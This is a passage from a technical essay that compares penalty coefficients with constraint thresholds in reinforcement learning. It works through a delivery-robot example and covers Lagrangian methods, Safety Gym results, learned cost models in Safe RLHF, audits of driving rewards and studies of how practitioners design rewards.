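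That last result is weak evidence about coefficients in general. Hu and colleagues used a trainer that combines ordinary reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best of a group of agents and varies them. The evolutionary part selected agents by reward alone, so it kept producing experience from agents that ignored the torque limit. They attribute the rise to this conflict between the two parts of the trainer. Their experiment supports the milder claim that a coefficient's effect depends on the training method as well as the task.

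### When no coefficient works

A finer search helps only if a working coefficient exists. Suppose the delivery robot can drive in two ways. Careful driving leads to 0 collisions and 10 deliveries per shift, and fast driving leads to 10 collisions and 60 deliveries. The manager sets a threshold of 4 collisions. The robot can meet it by driving fast on 40 per cent of shifts and carefully on the rest, averaging 4 collisions and 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 deliveries per shift.

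Now the manager tries to get the same result with a coefficient:

| Coefficient | Score of careful driving | Score of fast driving | Score of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Fast driving is the best policy when the coefficient is below 5, and careful driving is the best when it is above 5. At exactly 5, fast driving, careful driving and every mixture of the two score the same, so no coefficient makes the mixture the manager wants the only best policy.

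This happens because the frontier in the building with two ways of driving is a straight line, from 10 deliveries at no collisions to 60 deliveries at ten, so its slope is 5 everywhere. The shadow price is therefore 5 whether the threshold is 1, 4 or 9, and a coefficient of 5 doesn't specify which of these the manager chose. In the original building the frontier curves, so each slope corresponds to one number of collisions. A coefficient of 4.5 instead of 5 leads to 4.9 collisions there, but to 10 in the building with two ways of driving.

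The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* why this case is not unusual. A task with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no chance. So if the best policy under a constraint is a random mixture, even the correct multiplier only makes it tie with policies that break the limit or are needlessly cautious. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who picks at random, but a player who always picks rock can be exploited by a counter-strategy, unlike one who picks at random.

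Szepesvári uses the result to argue against a strong reading of Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints of this kind. Adding the cost to the reward doesn't reproduce the constrained problem, whatever weight it is given.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same difficulty in a simple monitoring task. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. It earns 1 per step at the middle point, and the designer sets a weight for each region, which is what the agent earns per step there. No choice of weights makes the agent divide its time as required. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, the most the layout allows,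 and can neglect one region altogether. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that region and stays there. If both are exactly 1, every behaviour earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour the required division.

The problem also affects the Lagrangian method, because at any moment the agent is training with one particular multiplier. Suppose the robot with two ways of driving has a threshold of 4 collisions, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at zero. At first it drives fast, which causes 6 collisions more than the threshold, so each update raises the multiplier by 0.6. After nine updates the multiplier reaches 5.4 and the robot switches to careful driving. Careful driving is 4 collisions below the threshold, so each update now lowers the multiplier by 0.4 until the robot switches back. From then on, the robot drives fast in two rounds out of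 every five.

Over those five rounds it averages exactly 4 collisions and 30 deliveries. But an engineer who stops training at any point gets a robot with either 0 collisions or 10. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the limits hold over the long run if the multiplier keeps changing, but that this doesn't guarantee a good policy at any moment. They therefore keep updating the multiplier after training and give it to the agent as an extra input, which records how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In a version of the monitoring task with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

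Szepesvári suggested changing the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly. In his small example, the policy settled on the right mixture with these speeds, but kept jumping between the extremes when they were reversed. He noted that in nearly all papers that used two speeds, the policy changed faster than the multiplier, and that he had not seen a complete proof that his version works.

It is less clear that anyone would want the mixture. Szepesvári himself doubts that randomness is acceptable in applications such as self-driving cars, because it makes decisions harder to explain and account for. People working on one of the robot's fast shifts would have 10 collisions around them, and the average of 4 might not reassure them. The randomness can be much less noticeable, though. With one constraint and finitely many situations, there is always a best policy that acts at random in at most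 one situation, perhaps at a busy junction.

Coefficients can do even worse if the manager rules out randomness. Suppose the robot has a third way of driving, with 4 collisions and 25 deliveries. This is now the best way to meet the threshold, but it scores higher than careful driving only if the coefficient is below 3.75, and higher than fast driving only if the coefficient is above 5.83. No coefficient meets both conditions, so none makes the third way the best choice or even ties it for best.

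Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a problem with a single adjustable number. Any coefficient below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, and any coefficient above 1 drives the constrained quantity to zero. They warn that this can happen in neural network training, where the frontier may bend inwards and a designer usually can't mix two networks. A designer also can't check for such a bend beforehand without solving the constrained problem near the limit.

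How often this matters in practice is an open question. In any task with finitely many situations and actions, the frontier consists of straight pieces, and a coefficient can single out only the corners between them. If thousands of corners lie close together, one will be near enough to the threshold. The difficulty is serious when the agent has only a few very different ways of doing the task.

### Coefficients that researchers replaced with targets

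Reinforcement learning researchers have faced the same choice when designing their own algorithms, and in two well-known cases they replaced a coefficient with a target.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, is meant to prevent one large policy change from ruining what the agent has learned. The theory behind it penalizes changes to the policy, but the coefficient it recommends would make each change tiny. Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably, so they instead limited how much the probabilities of the agent's actions could shift in each update. They used a limit of 0.01 for both simulated robots and Atari video games.

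Soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably so that it keeps trying new things. The weight of this bonus has to suit the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and grows as the agent improves. In a second version later that year, the designer sets a target for the randomness of the actions, and the algorithm finds the weight. Haarnoja and colleagues used a simple rule for the target, minus the number of quantities the agent controls. A robot with six motors gets a target of −6 and one with eight motors a target of −8. (The measure of randomness they used can be negative.)

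Both targets carry over between tasks because they describe the agent's actions and not its reward. This is good evidence that a target can be easier to reuse than a coefficient, but weak evidence about what people find natural. Researchers kept these numbers because they worked; nobody has a preference for a policy change of 0.01, and few people could picture one.

Later work has used both limits and fixed coefficients. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* describes limits on policy change as common, and the version of PPO in Safety Gym stops an update early rather than penalizing change in the policy. But Hu and colleagues used soft actor-critic with the weight of the entropy bonus fixed at 0.1 for all their robots, five years after an entropy target was added to the algorithm.

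Fixed penalties remain common for requirements on what a system does. Ramirez and colleagues argue against them and describe them as the usual practice in deep learning, but they also list large projects that used Lagrangian methods, including one that enforced fairness across 100 groups of people and one that set safety thresholds for a language model. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, still chose its penalties by trying several for each task. Ramirez and colleagues think more people would adopt constrained methods if those methods didn't add new settings to tune.

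### When the threshold is missed

A designer who replaces a coefficient with a threshold relies on the algorithm to enforce the threshold. The best-known test of whether algorithms can do this is Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each of their 18 environments, with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average excess over the limit and the average reward, both relative to PPO trained without regard to cost.

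| Algorithm | Excess cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.018 | 0.33 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.78 |

In an environment where PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps, these ratios would mean about 28 steps for PPO with a multiplier, 27 for TRPO with a multiplier and 84 for CPO. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit of 25. CPO, which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update, did not, and Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in its approximations. A designer who set that limit and trained with CPO would have missed it by about as much as one who guessed a coefficient badly.

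The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost most of the reward, and it is hard to say how much of that loss was unavoidable. Their worst results came from Doggo, a four-legged robot. Unconstrained PPO learned to make it walk and earned high rewards, but with a multiplier, PPO's reward was zero and TRPO's was about 5 per cent of the unconstrained level. Both methods nearly met the limit, mainly because the robot achieved very little. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each method can do.

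In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues also did not run the comparison that would test their main objection to penalties. They trained agents that ignored cost and agents that had a cost limit, but none with a fixed penalty coefficient. Their results show that a threshold can be enforced reasonably well, but they don't show how many tries a designer would have needed to get the same cost with a penalty.

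In other experiments, thresholds were harder to meet. On two of the five robots that Hu and colleagues trained, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, no method met the torque limit, including those that adjusted their own multipliers. The Minitaur robot swung between walking too fast and too slowly when it had a single multiplier, and was steadier when the multiplier could vary with the situation. It also missed a target speed of 0.6 metres per second after training only on speeds up to 0.5.

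Roy and colleagues found that a multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise training if the agent takes a long time to discover the required behaviour. They therefore scaled the multipliers so that the multipliers and the main reward's weight add up to 1. With many constraints, this left the main reward with almost no weight while the agent was still learning to satisfy them, so they added another constraint for success at the main task.

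Ramirez and colleagues also had to add a setting. In their problem where no penalty coefficient works, the ordinary Lagrangian rule didn't settle on the answer either. When they added a remedy like that of Stooke and colleagues, with a damping coefficient of 40, it settled on the answer at every limit they tested. The designer has to choose the damping coefficient, and a poor choice can bring the swings back. But every value above a certain point allows the method to settle, so the choice doesn't have to be exact.

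A multiplier that keeps growing can be a useful warning, since Ramirez and colleagues note that it often means the limit is impossible to meet. A large fixed penalty provides no such warning. Neither method accounts for differences between the training data and the conditions in which the system will work. A robot that averages 4 collisions in a simulated building may average 7 in the real one, whether the engineer reached the 4 with a threshold or with the seventh coefficient tried.

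## Can a threshold be chosen before the trade-off is known?

The case for thresholds depends on someone knowing what limit to set, and often nobody does. Ding and colleagues give the example of a system whose users share a fixed budget, where the operator knows the total but not how large each user's share should be. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, point out that people can often find out how much a requirement reduces performance only by solving the learning problem. The manager of the delivery robot might think before training that a limit of 1 collision per shift is reasonable, and learn only afterwards that the robot can make 20 deliveries under that limit but 40 under a limit of 4.

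This mirrors Ray and colleagues' complaint that a designer can't foresee what a coefficient will do. Researchers have found several ways to avoid fixing the limit in advance, but each still needs a number or a judgement from a person.

### Finding the limit by stating a price

Hounie and colleagues let the training process loosen a requirement when meeting it would cost too much performance. Ding and colleagues brought this idea to reinforcement learning with their rising price for relaxing a preferred limit. In their mathematics, the preferred limit is a nominal threshold d₀, and a function h(ξ) gives the total price of relaxing it by an amount ξ (the Greek letter xi), with h(0) = 0. The algorithm solves this problem:

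maximise J_r(π) − h(ξ) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d₀ + ξ

(Ding and colleagues write their constraints as minimum requirements, so their ξ has the opposite sign.) At the solution, the price of relaxing the limit slightly further equals the shadow price:

h′(ξ) = V′(d₀ + ξ)

Ding and colleagues call this point a resilient equilibrium. As the limit loosens, the gain from loosening it further shrinks or stays the same while the drawback of doing so grows, so there is only one such point.

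Suppose the delivery manager sets a nominal threshold of 1 collision and chooses h(ξ) = ξ², measured in deliveries. Relaxing the limit by ξ = 1, 2 or 3 collisions then counts as a loss of 1, 4 or 9 deliveries. The marginal loss is 2ξ, and the marginal gain is the slope of the frontier, 10/√(1 + ξ).

| Limit (collisions) | Relaxation ξ | Marginal gain in deliveries | Marginal price in deliveries |
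|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.8 | 4 |
| 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The limit settles at about 3.6 collisions, which allows 38 deliveries. The algorithm reaches this limit without being given the frontier. In each round it improves the policy for the current multiplier, raises the multiplier if collisions exceed the current limit, and loosens the limit if the multiplier is higher than the marginal price.

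The manager never had to name 3.6, but did have to say how many deliveries an extra collision is worth, and the method used that to find the threshold. If h were linear, with h(ξ) = 5ξ, the limit would settle at 4 collisions, where the shadow price is 5, just as it does with a fixed coefficient of 5. With h(ξ) = ξ², the robot solves the same problem as one penalized by the square of the number of collisions above 1. The manager wants the resulting compromise between deliveries and collisions, whereas a designer who uses such a penalty to enforce a cap does not.

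A rising penalty is less sensitive to the manager's choice of setting than a fixed one. Doubling h lowers the limit from 3.6 collisions to 2.6, and halving it raises the limit to 5.3. With a fixed coefficient of 5, doubling the coefficient reduces collisions from 4 to 1, and halving it increases them to 16. But the method depends on the scale of the reward, as coefficients do. If a programmer scores each delivery as 10 points and leaves h unchanged, the limit rises to about 14 collisions.

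The resilient method is most useful when the nominal threshold is impossible to meet. Ding and colleagues tested it on Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' monitoring task and a larger version of it, and deliberately made the minimum times for two of the areas impossible to meet. In the larger version, a robot trained with an algorithm that could not relax the minimums neglected the third area altogether, while the robot trained with the resilient method divided its time among all three. In the smaller version, the method relaxed the two minimums by different amounts, according to how hard each was to meet, although the designer had penalized relaxing either one equally.

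### Picking the limit after training

Another remedy is to train one policy for many thresholds and choose a threshold afterwards. The agent receives a threshold as an input and learns how to behave at each threshold. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with an agent that learns by trial and error. Most methods that learn from recorded data still fix the threshold before training, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

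Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, treat the threshold as a budget that the agent tracks as it acts. Their method first ignores the reward and learns the lowest future cost the agent could achieve after each action. It then pairs the recorded steps with randomly chosen budgets and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can, using only actions whose lowest future cost is within the budget.

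Subtracting each collision from the budget works only if outcomes aren't random. Otherwise, the method carries over the spare budget, which is the amount above the lowest cost the agent can expect. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 4 and turns into a corridor that is equally likely to be crowded, with a minimum of 5 expected collisions, or empty, with a minimum of 1. The lowest cost it can expect is 3, so 1 is spare. The budget then becomes 6 if the corridor is crowded and 2 if it is empty, which still averages 4. The dial therefore sets an average, as an ordinary threshold does, rather than a cap on each shift.

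With such a robot, the manager could try settings of 1, 4 and 9, see 20, 40 and 60 deliveries, and then decide. The manager is still choosing a threshold, but knows how many deliveries each one allows. Someone also has to choose the range of budgets for training, and no setting can push the cost below the lowest achievable level. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, actual costs followed the chosen limit closely. A simpler method did so only for limits within the range of costs in its data. Beyond that range, its costs rose sharply in one task and its reward fell sharply in others.

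The costs these methods produce may also differ from the chosen threshold. Brahmanage and Kumar tested several of the methods at three thresholds per task. Across 21 robot tasks, costs averaged 57 per cent of the limit with their own method and 318 per cent with the least accurate rival. At those rates, a delivery robot with a limit of 4 collisions would have about 2.3 with their method and 12.7 with the rival. A manager should therefore choose a setting by its measured collisions and deliveries, not by its stated threshold.

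A designer could also build a dial that adjusts the coefficient after training, and turn it until the robot has 4 collisions. This would remove much of Ray and colleagues' objection to coefficients.

### Revising a limit

Most designers can't adjust the threshold after training, so they set one, look at the trained agent, and try another. This is trial and error, which thresholds were supposed to replace. But each new threshold describes an outcome that people can judge before the agent is retrained. A manager who wants to raise the limit from 1 collision to 4 can first ask the people who work in the corridors whether they would accept that. If the manager instead wants to lower a penalty coefficient from 10 to 5, the robot has to be retrained before anyone can tell what the change would mean for those people, unless they are content to argue about how large the penalty should be.

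The reply works as long as the manager can still refuse to loosen the limit. Someone who loosens it after every disappointing result is treating it as a tuning parameter, as Wagner and colleagues complain. Revising a limit after seeing results also reveals how many deliveries the manager would give up to avoid a collision. If they accept three more collisions for 20 more deliveries, avoiding a collision is worth at most 6.7 deliveries to them on average. If they then refuse a fifth collision that would bring another 4.7 deliveries, avoiding that one is worth more than 4.7 to them. These choices provide roughly the information needed to set a coefficient, but the manager makes them by judging concrete outcomes.

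### Learning the limit from an expert's behaviour

Someone who can't state a limit may still be able to demonstrate careful work. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) infer a cost function from recordings of an expert. Their method first trains an agent to maximise reward while keeping its average cost under the current cost function within a threshold. It then changes the cost function to make the agents trained so far as costly as possible while keeping the expert's average cost within the same threshold. The two steps alternate until any behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's exceeds the threshold.

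Gaurav and colleagues fix the threshold beforehand. They explain that this loses nothing, because multiplying the cost function and the threshold by the same number gives an equivalent constraint. Suppose a skilled operator steers the delivery robot by remote control and averages 4 collisions per shift. With a threshold of 10, the method could learn a cost of 2.5 per collision, and with a threshold of 1, a cost of 0.25. Both allow 4 collisions per shift, because the limit comes from how the operator drove and the chosen threshold only sets the unit of cost.

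The designer therefore has to choose the right expert. The method always permits whatever the expert did, so it learns a looser limit from a clumsy operator than from a careful one. The designer must also supply the expert's reward function. Gaurav and colleagues assume it is given because it is hard to tell from behavior whether someone is obeying a constraint or pursuing a reward. If the operator drove slowly to save the battery and the designer didn't know, the method could attribute the slow driving to a safety constraint.

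A method that uses a threshold can also need a penalty coefficient. Gaurav and colleagues found that the Lagrangian approach made their cost function oscillate, so they instead use a fixed weight to penalise expert costs above the threshold. They call the choice of this weight crucial, but it affects how well the method learns the constraint and doesn't set how much harm is acceptable.

### Learning the limit from safe and unsafe labels

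The learned cost function of Li and colleagues, with its threshold of zero, comes from two kinds of answers: which of two episodes is safer, and whether each one is safe or unsafe. To place the zero, their method treats every "safe" label as a comparison with an imaginary episode that lies exactly on the border. If the learned cost of an episode is C, the probability that someone labels it unsafe is

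σ(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

which is 50 per cent at C = 0, higher above zero and lower below it.

The limit is then implicit in the labels. In the robot and driving experiments, a program that knew the true cost and threshold provided all the labels, answering 20,000 queries for each method. For the task of travelling to goals, it labelled an episode unsafe if the cost exceeded 20, so the labels encoded that threshold. With human labellers, they would instead reflect each person's own idea of an acceptable episode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes consistent labels, which is a demanding assumption for people who can't say where their limit lies.

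Even with perfect labels, an agent can satisfy the learned limit and break the true one. When the cost was learned with the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to learn scores from comparisons, the agent that had to press buttons reached an average learned cost of −0.51, below the learned limit of zero. Its average true cost was 50.8, above the true limit of 40.

Comparisons mainly teach a model the order of episodes, while a limit on an average depends on how bad the worst episodes are. Suppose a delivery robot has 2 collisions in each of nine shifts and 40 in the tenth. The average is 5.8, which breaks a limit of 4. A cost function that gives the nine good shifts −1 and the bad one +2 ranks and labels every shift correctly, but its average is −0.7, so the robot passes.

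Li and colleagues correct for this by training the cost function to score unsafe episodes above a margin instead of just above zero. Their version met the true limit in all three navigation tasks, with a cost of 37.5 in the button task. The margin is one more setting, and in their tests 1 worked best, while 0.1 left the agent too reckless and 2 made it too cautious. Later in training, the method adjusts the margin automatically so that the share of episodes it classifies as unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe.

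### Limits on harmful text

Learned costs matter most for language models, because nobody can count harm in a text the way a robot's software counts collisions. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates helpfulness from harmlessness by using one set of human judgements to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and another to train a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. The language model then maximises the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harmfulness score, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the balance between them. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a cost model from this work, with a threshold that the user has to specify.

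A point of learned cost isn't a natural unit in the way a collision is. If the cost model learned only from comparisons, even its zero would be arbitrary, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the comparisons the same. Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" fix the zero point, as in Li and colleagues' method. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) accordingly counts a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. If the scores are well calibrated, a response with a cost of 0 has a 50% chance of being labelled unsafe, and one with a cost of −4 has a chance of less than 2%.

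An average of −4 is much harder to interpret. Every response could score −4, or nine in ten could score −5 and the tenth +5, in which case about a tenth of the responses are harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) first requires every response to have a cost of zero or less, with zero chosen for simplicity. It then limits only the average, because the stricter requirement is hard to enforce with neural networks. A trained model may not meet even a limit on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit.

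The labels may not keep the zero point fixed either. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that comparisons can outweigh them, since ten responses need only ten labels but allow 45 comparisons. A comparison of two harmless responses must still rank one as more harmful, and enough of these comparisons can push that response's cost above zero. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says it can't realistically be done without a lockpick. The cost model from *Safe RLHF* rated this harmless answer unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to the model's sensitivity to words such as "lock picking".

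Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on labels alone, so that it gives each response a score between 0 and 1. A limit on the average score is easier to understand, because the average is roughly the model's estimate of the share of responses that are unsafe. But the limit's meaning still depends on the labelling rule. They label anything that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's intention, so the same limit is stricter than it would be under a rule that made exceptions for purposes such as writing a novel.

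Pandit and colleagues also drop the Lagrange multiplier and use a fixed coefficient to penalize any average cost above the limit. They prove that the excess is at most ε if the coefficient is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. With rewards of up to 10 and a tolerated excess of 0.05, the coefficient would have to be at least 200. In practice, they use a moderate coefficient rather than one calculated from the largest reward.

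Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how researchers choose a limit on a learned cost. They leave the language model as it is, generate 20 responses to each prompt and pick the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. They find λ from a sample of 2,000 prompts. Their limit was −4 for a version of the Llama model and 0.8 for a version of Qwen, because Llama already had a low average cost and Qwen needed more room. To show that this choice was principled, they tried other limits for Llama:

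| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5 | impossible | – |

The test shows that the method enforces whatever limit it is given, but not that −4 is the right one. A limit of −3 restricts nothing and a limit of −5 is impossible, so the useful limits lie in a narrow range that nobody could have guessed without measuring this model. The threshold here has the same defect that Ray and colleagues found in coefficients. The multipliers are arguably more informative than the limits, because the jump from 1.66 to 17.4 shows that tightening the limit by the last quarter of a point sacrifices a lot of reward.

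It is also unclear how much difference a point of learned cost makes to a reader. When Chittepu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate Llama's chosen responses, the ratings hardly changed whether λ was zero, 0.6 or 2. They attribute this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. That is plausible, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the difference. In a small language-model experiment by Li and colleagues, when the average cost fell from 1.10 to −0.57, a judge model preferred the responses for harmlessness 6.5 percentage points more often. Two other methods differed by only 0.06 in cost but by 5.6 points in this preference rate.

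The reply that each revised threshold describes an outcome is therefore weak here. Nobody outside the project can say whether they would accept a move from −4 to −4.25. Developers could make the limit meaningful by stating it as a count, such as at most 5 harmful responses in 1,000 found by human reviewers, and then adjusting the limit on the learned cost until the model passes. The count would be a threshold in the sense that Ray and colleagues had in mind, but engineers would tune the −4.25 by retraining and checking, much as they would tune a penalty coefficient.

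## How well people state weights and penalties

The experiments so far have mostly tested algorithms, but researchers have also studied how people set weights. In reinforcement learning, they have audited published reward functions and watched practitioners write new ones. In decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ in several ways, psychologists have collected people's weights since the 1970s. Most of this work involves several weights at once rather than a single coefficient for a separately counted cost, so it is only indirect evidence about penalty coefficients.

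### The crash rates that published rewards accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They examined ten in detail, and for nine of those they could calculate how the reward function weighs a crash against a successful trip.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the total reward that nine published reward functions give to a car that reaches its destination, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to crash, but seven of the nine functions give the crash more reward than staying parked.

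One of the seven reward functions, for driving through a roundabout, subtracts 10 points for a collision. That penalty is small, because the car earns about 49 points a second at its best speed. It can look severe because the reward is given per time step, which lasts a tenth of a second and earns the car only about 5 points. Knox and colleagues calculate that a trip that ends in a crash halfway through scores 601.5, while staying parked scores −50.

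For the two reward functions that rank the trips correctly, Knox and colleagues calculated how many crashes they would accept. If a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, driving earns the same on average as staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. One of these functions is for crossing an intersection, a distance of about 20 metres. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Solving for p gives

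p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Driving therefore earns more than waiting if the car crashes less than about once in six crossings, or once every 110 metres. With the other function, for driving among pedestrians, the break-even rate is about one crash per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues compared these rates with estimates for American drivers aged 16 and 17 who are over the legal alcohol limit. Even the stricter function would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. The teenagers are estimated to drive roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, equivalent to 100,000 crossings of the intersection. For the intersection reward to favour driving only at that collision rate or lower, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

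The comparison is harsh in some ways. Intersections are more dangerous per kilometre than most roads, the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and one of the nine papers is about a racing game. The penalties may also not reflect how bad anyone thought a crash was. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. A designer might keep the penalty small so that a car that drives badly at first can still learn, but Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty could start small and rise to its proper value during training.

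The audit is weak evidence about what designers believe, but good evidence that the consequences of a penalty can be hard to see from its size. A penalty of 10 points looks reasonable until someone calculates that it makes one crash every 110 metres acceptable, a rate anyone would reject.

### Practitioners at work

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards. They surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent to play a small game.

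In the game, the agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants wrote a reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could train an agent, look at the result and then change the numbers. On average, they tried about four sets.

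A reward was correct if an agent that maximised it would also do as well as possible at the game. Of the participants' final rewards, 83 per cent were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent were also correct when they were in opposite corners. Giving 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked in every layout, but 97 per cent of participants chose something more complicated.

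Booth and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to a habit shared by 83 per cent of participants, who ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for the whole game. An agent that does so collects 0.3 points on most steps, while one that sets out for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose a point per step walking back. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned rewards adding up over time.

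The same habit would explain a collision penalty of 10 points for a car that earns 49 points a second. The habit is especially risky with penalty coefficients, because a coefficient has to outweigh everything the agent can gain over an episode by causing harm, and that total is hard to guess from the size of a single reward. But much of what went wrong in the study applies to hand-written rewards in general, and a designer who uses a threshold has to write a reward too.

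Practitioners also have trouble judging rewards that someone else has written. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same game and asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two finished reward functions. The practitioners had videos of 12 episodes and a best-to-worst ranking that they believed came from an expert. In 65 per cent of their choices, they picked the reward that trained the better agent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. One participant wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

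The practitioners' choices improved greatly when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. They chose correctly 93 per cent of the time with the scores, and 95 per cent with an added chart of the disagreements. The score is 1 if the reward puts every pair of episodes in the same order as the expert and −1 if it reverses every pair. Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than a parked car, although the reward looks safe. If the expert disagrees about that pair and agrees about the other five, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

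*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested a task closer to choosing penalties. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. All of them could see how many points their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw the agreement score. They could change the weights as often as they liked but could not train an agent. Agents later trained with the weights from the group that saw the score landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group.

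These averages come from very few people. The standard error for the group of five is as large as its average, which could happen if one person's weights nearly always worked and the other four people's weights almost never did. Even with the score, participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

Some weights hardly matter, however. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) tested rewards for simulated people who point at and track targets with their arms. When the reward had no penalty for effort, changing the weight on the distance to the target by a factor of 1,000 made hardly any difference. The paper concludes that designers can use a fairly wide range of weights if they follow some basic principles. But the effort penalty had to be balanced against the distance weight, because the simulated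 person failed the task if the penalty was too large. The effort penalty most resembles a penalty coefficient, since it works against the task.

### When importance depends on the range

Decision analysts have found a more specific error in the weights people give. In a common method, someone scores every option from 0 to 100 on each attribute, with 0 for the worst option and 100 for the best. They multiply the scores by weights that add up to 100 per cent and choose the option with the highest total. The weights have to depend on how much the options differ on each attribute. If all the robots for sale have almost the same number of collisions, collisions should carry little weight, however much the buyer cares about safety.

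Suppose the delivery manager thinks a collision is as bad as losing five deliveries. The robots for sale have between 1 and 9 collisions per shift and make between 30 and 60 deliveries. Going from the most collisions to the fewest is worth 8 × 5 = 40 deliveries, and going from the fewest deliveries to the most is worth 30. The correct weights are therefore in the ratio 40 to 30, or about 57 per cent for collisions and 43 per cent for deliveries.

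A year later, the manager has to choose between a robot that has 4 collisions and makes 30 deliveries and one that has 5 collisions and makes 60 deliveries. Avoiding the extra collision is worth five deliveries, and the second robot makes 30 more, so the correct weights are now 5 to 30.

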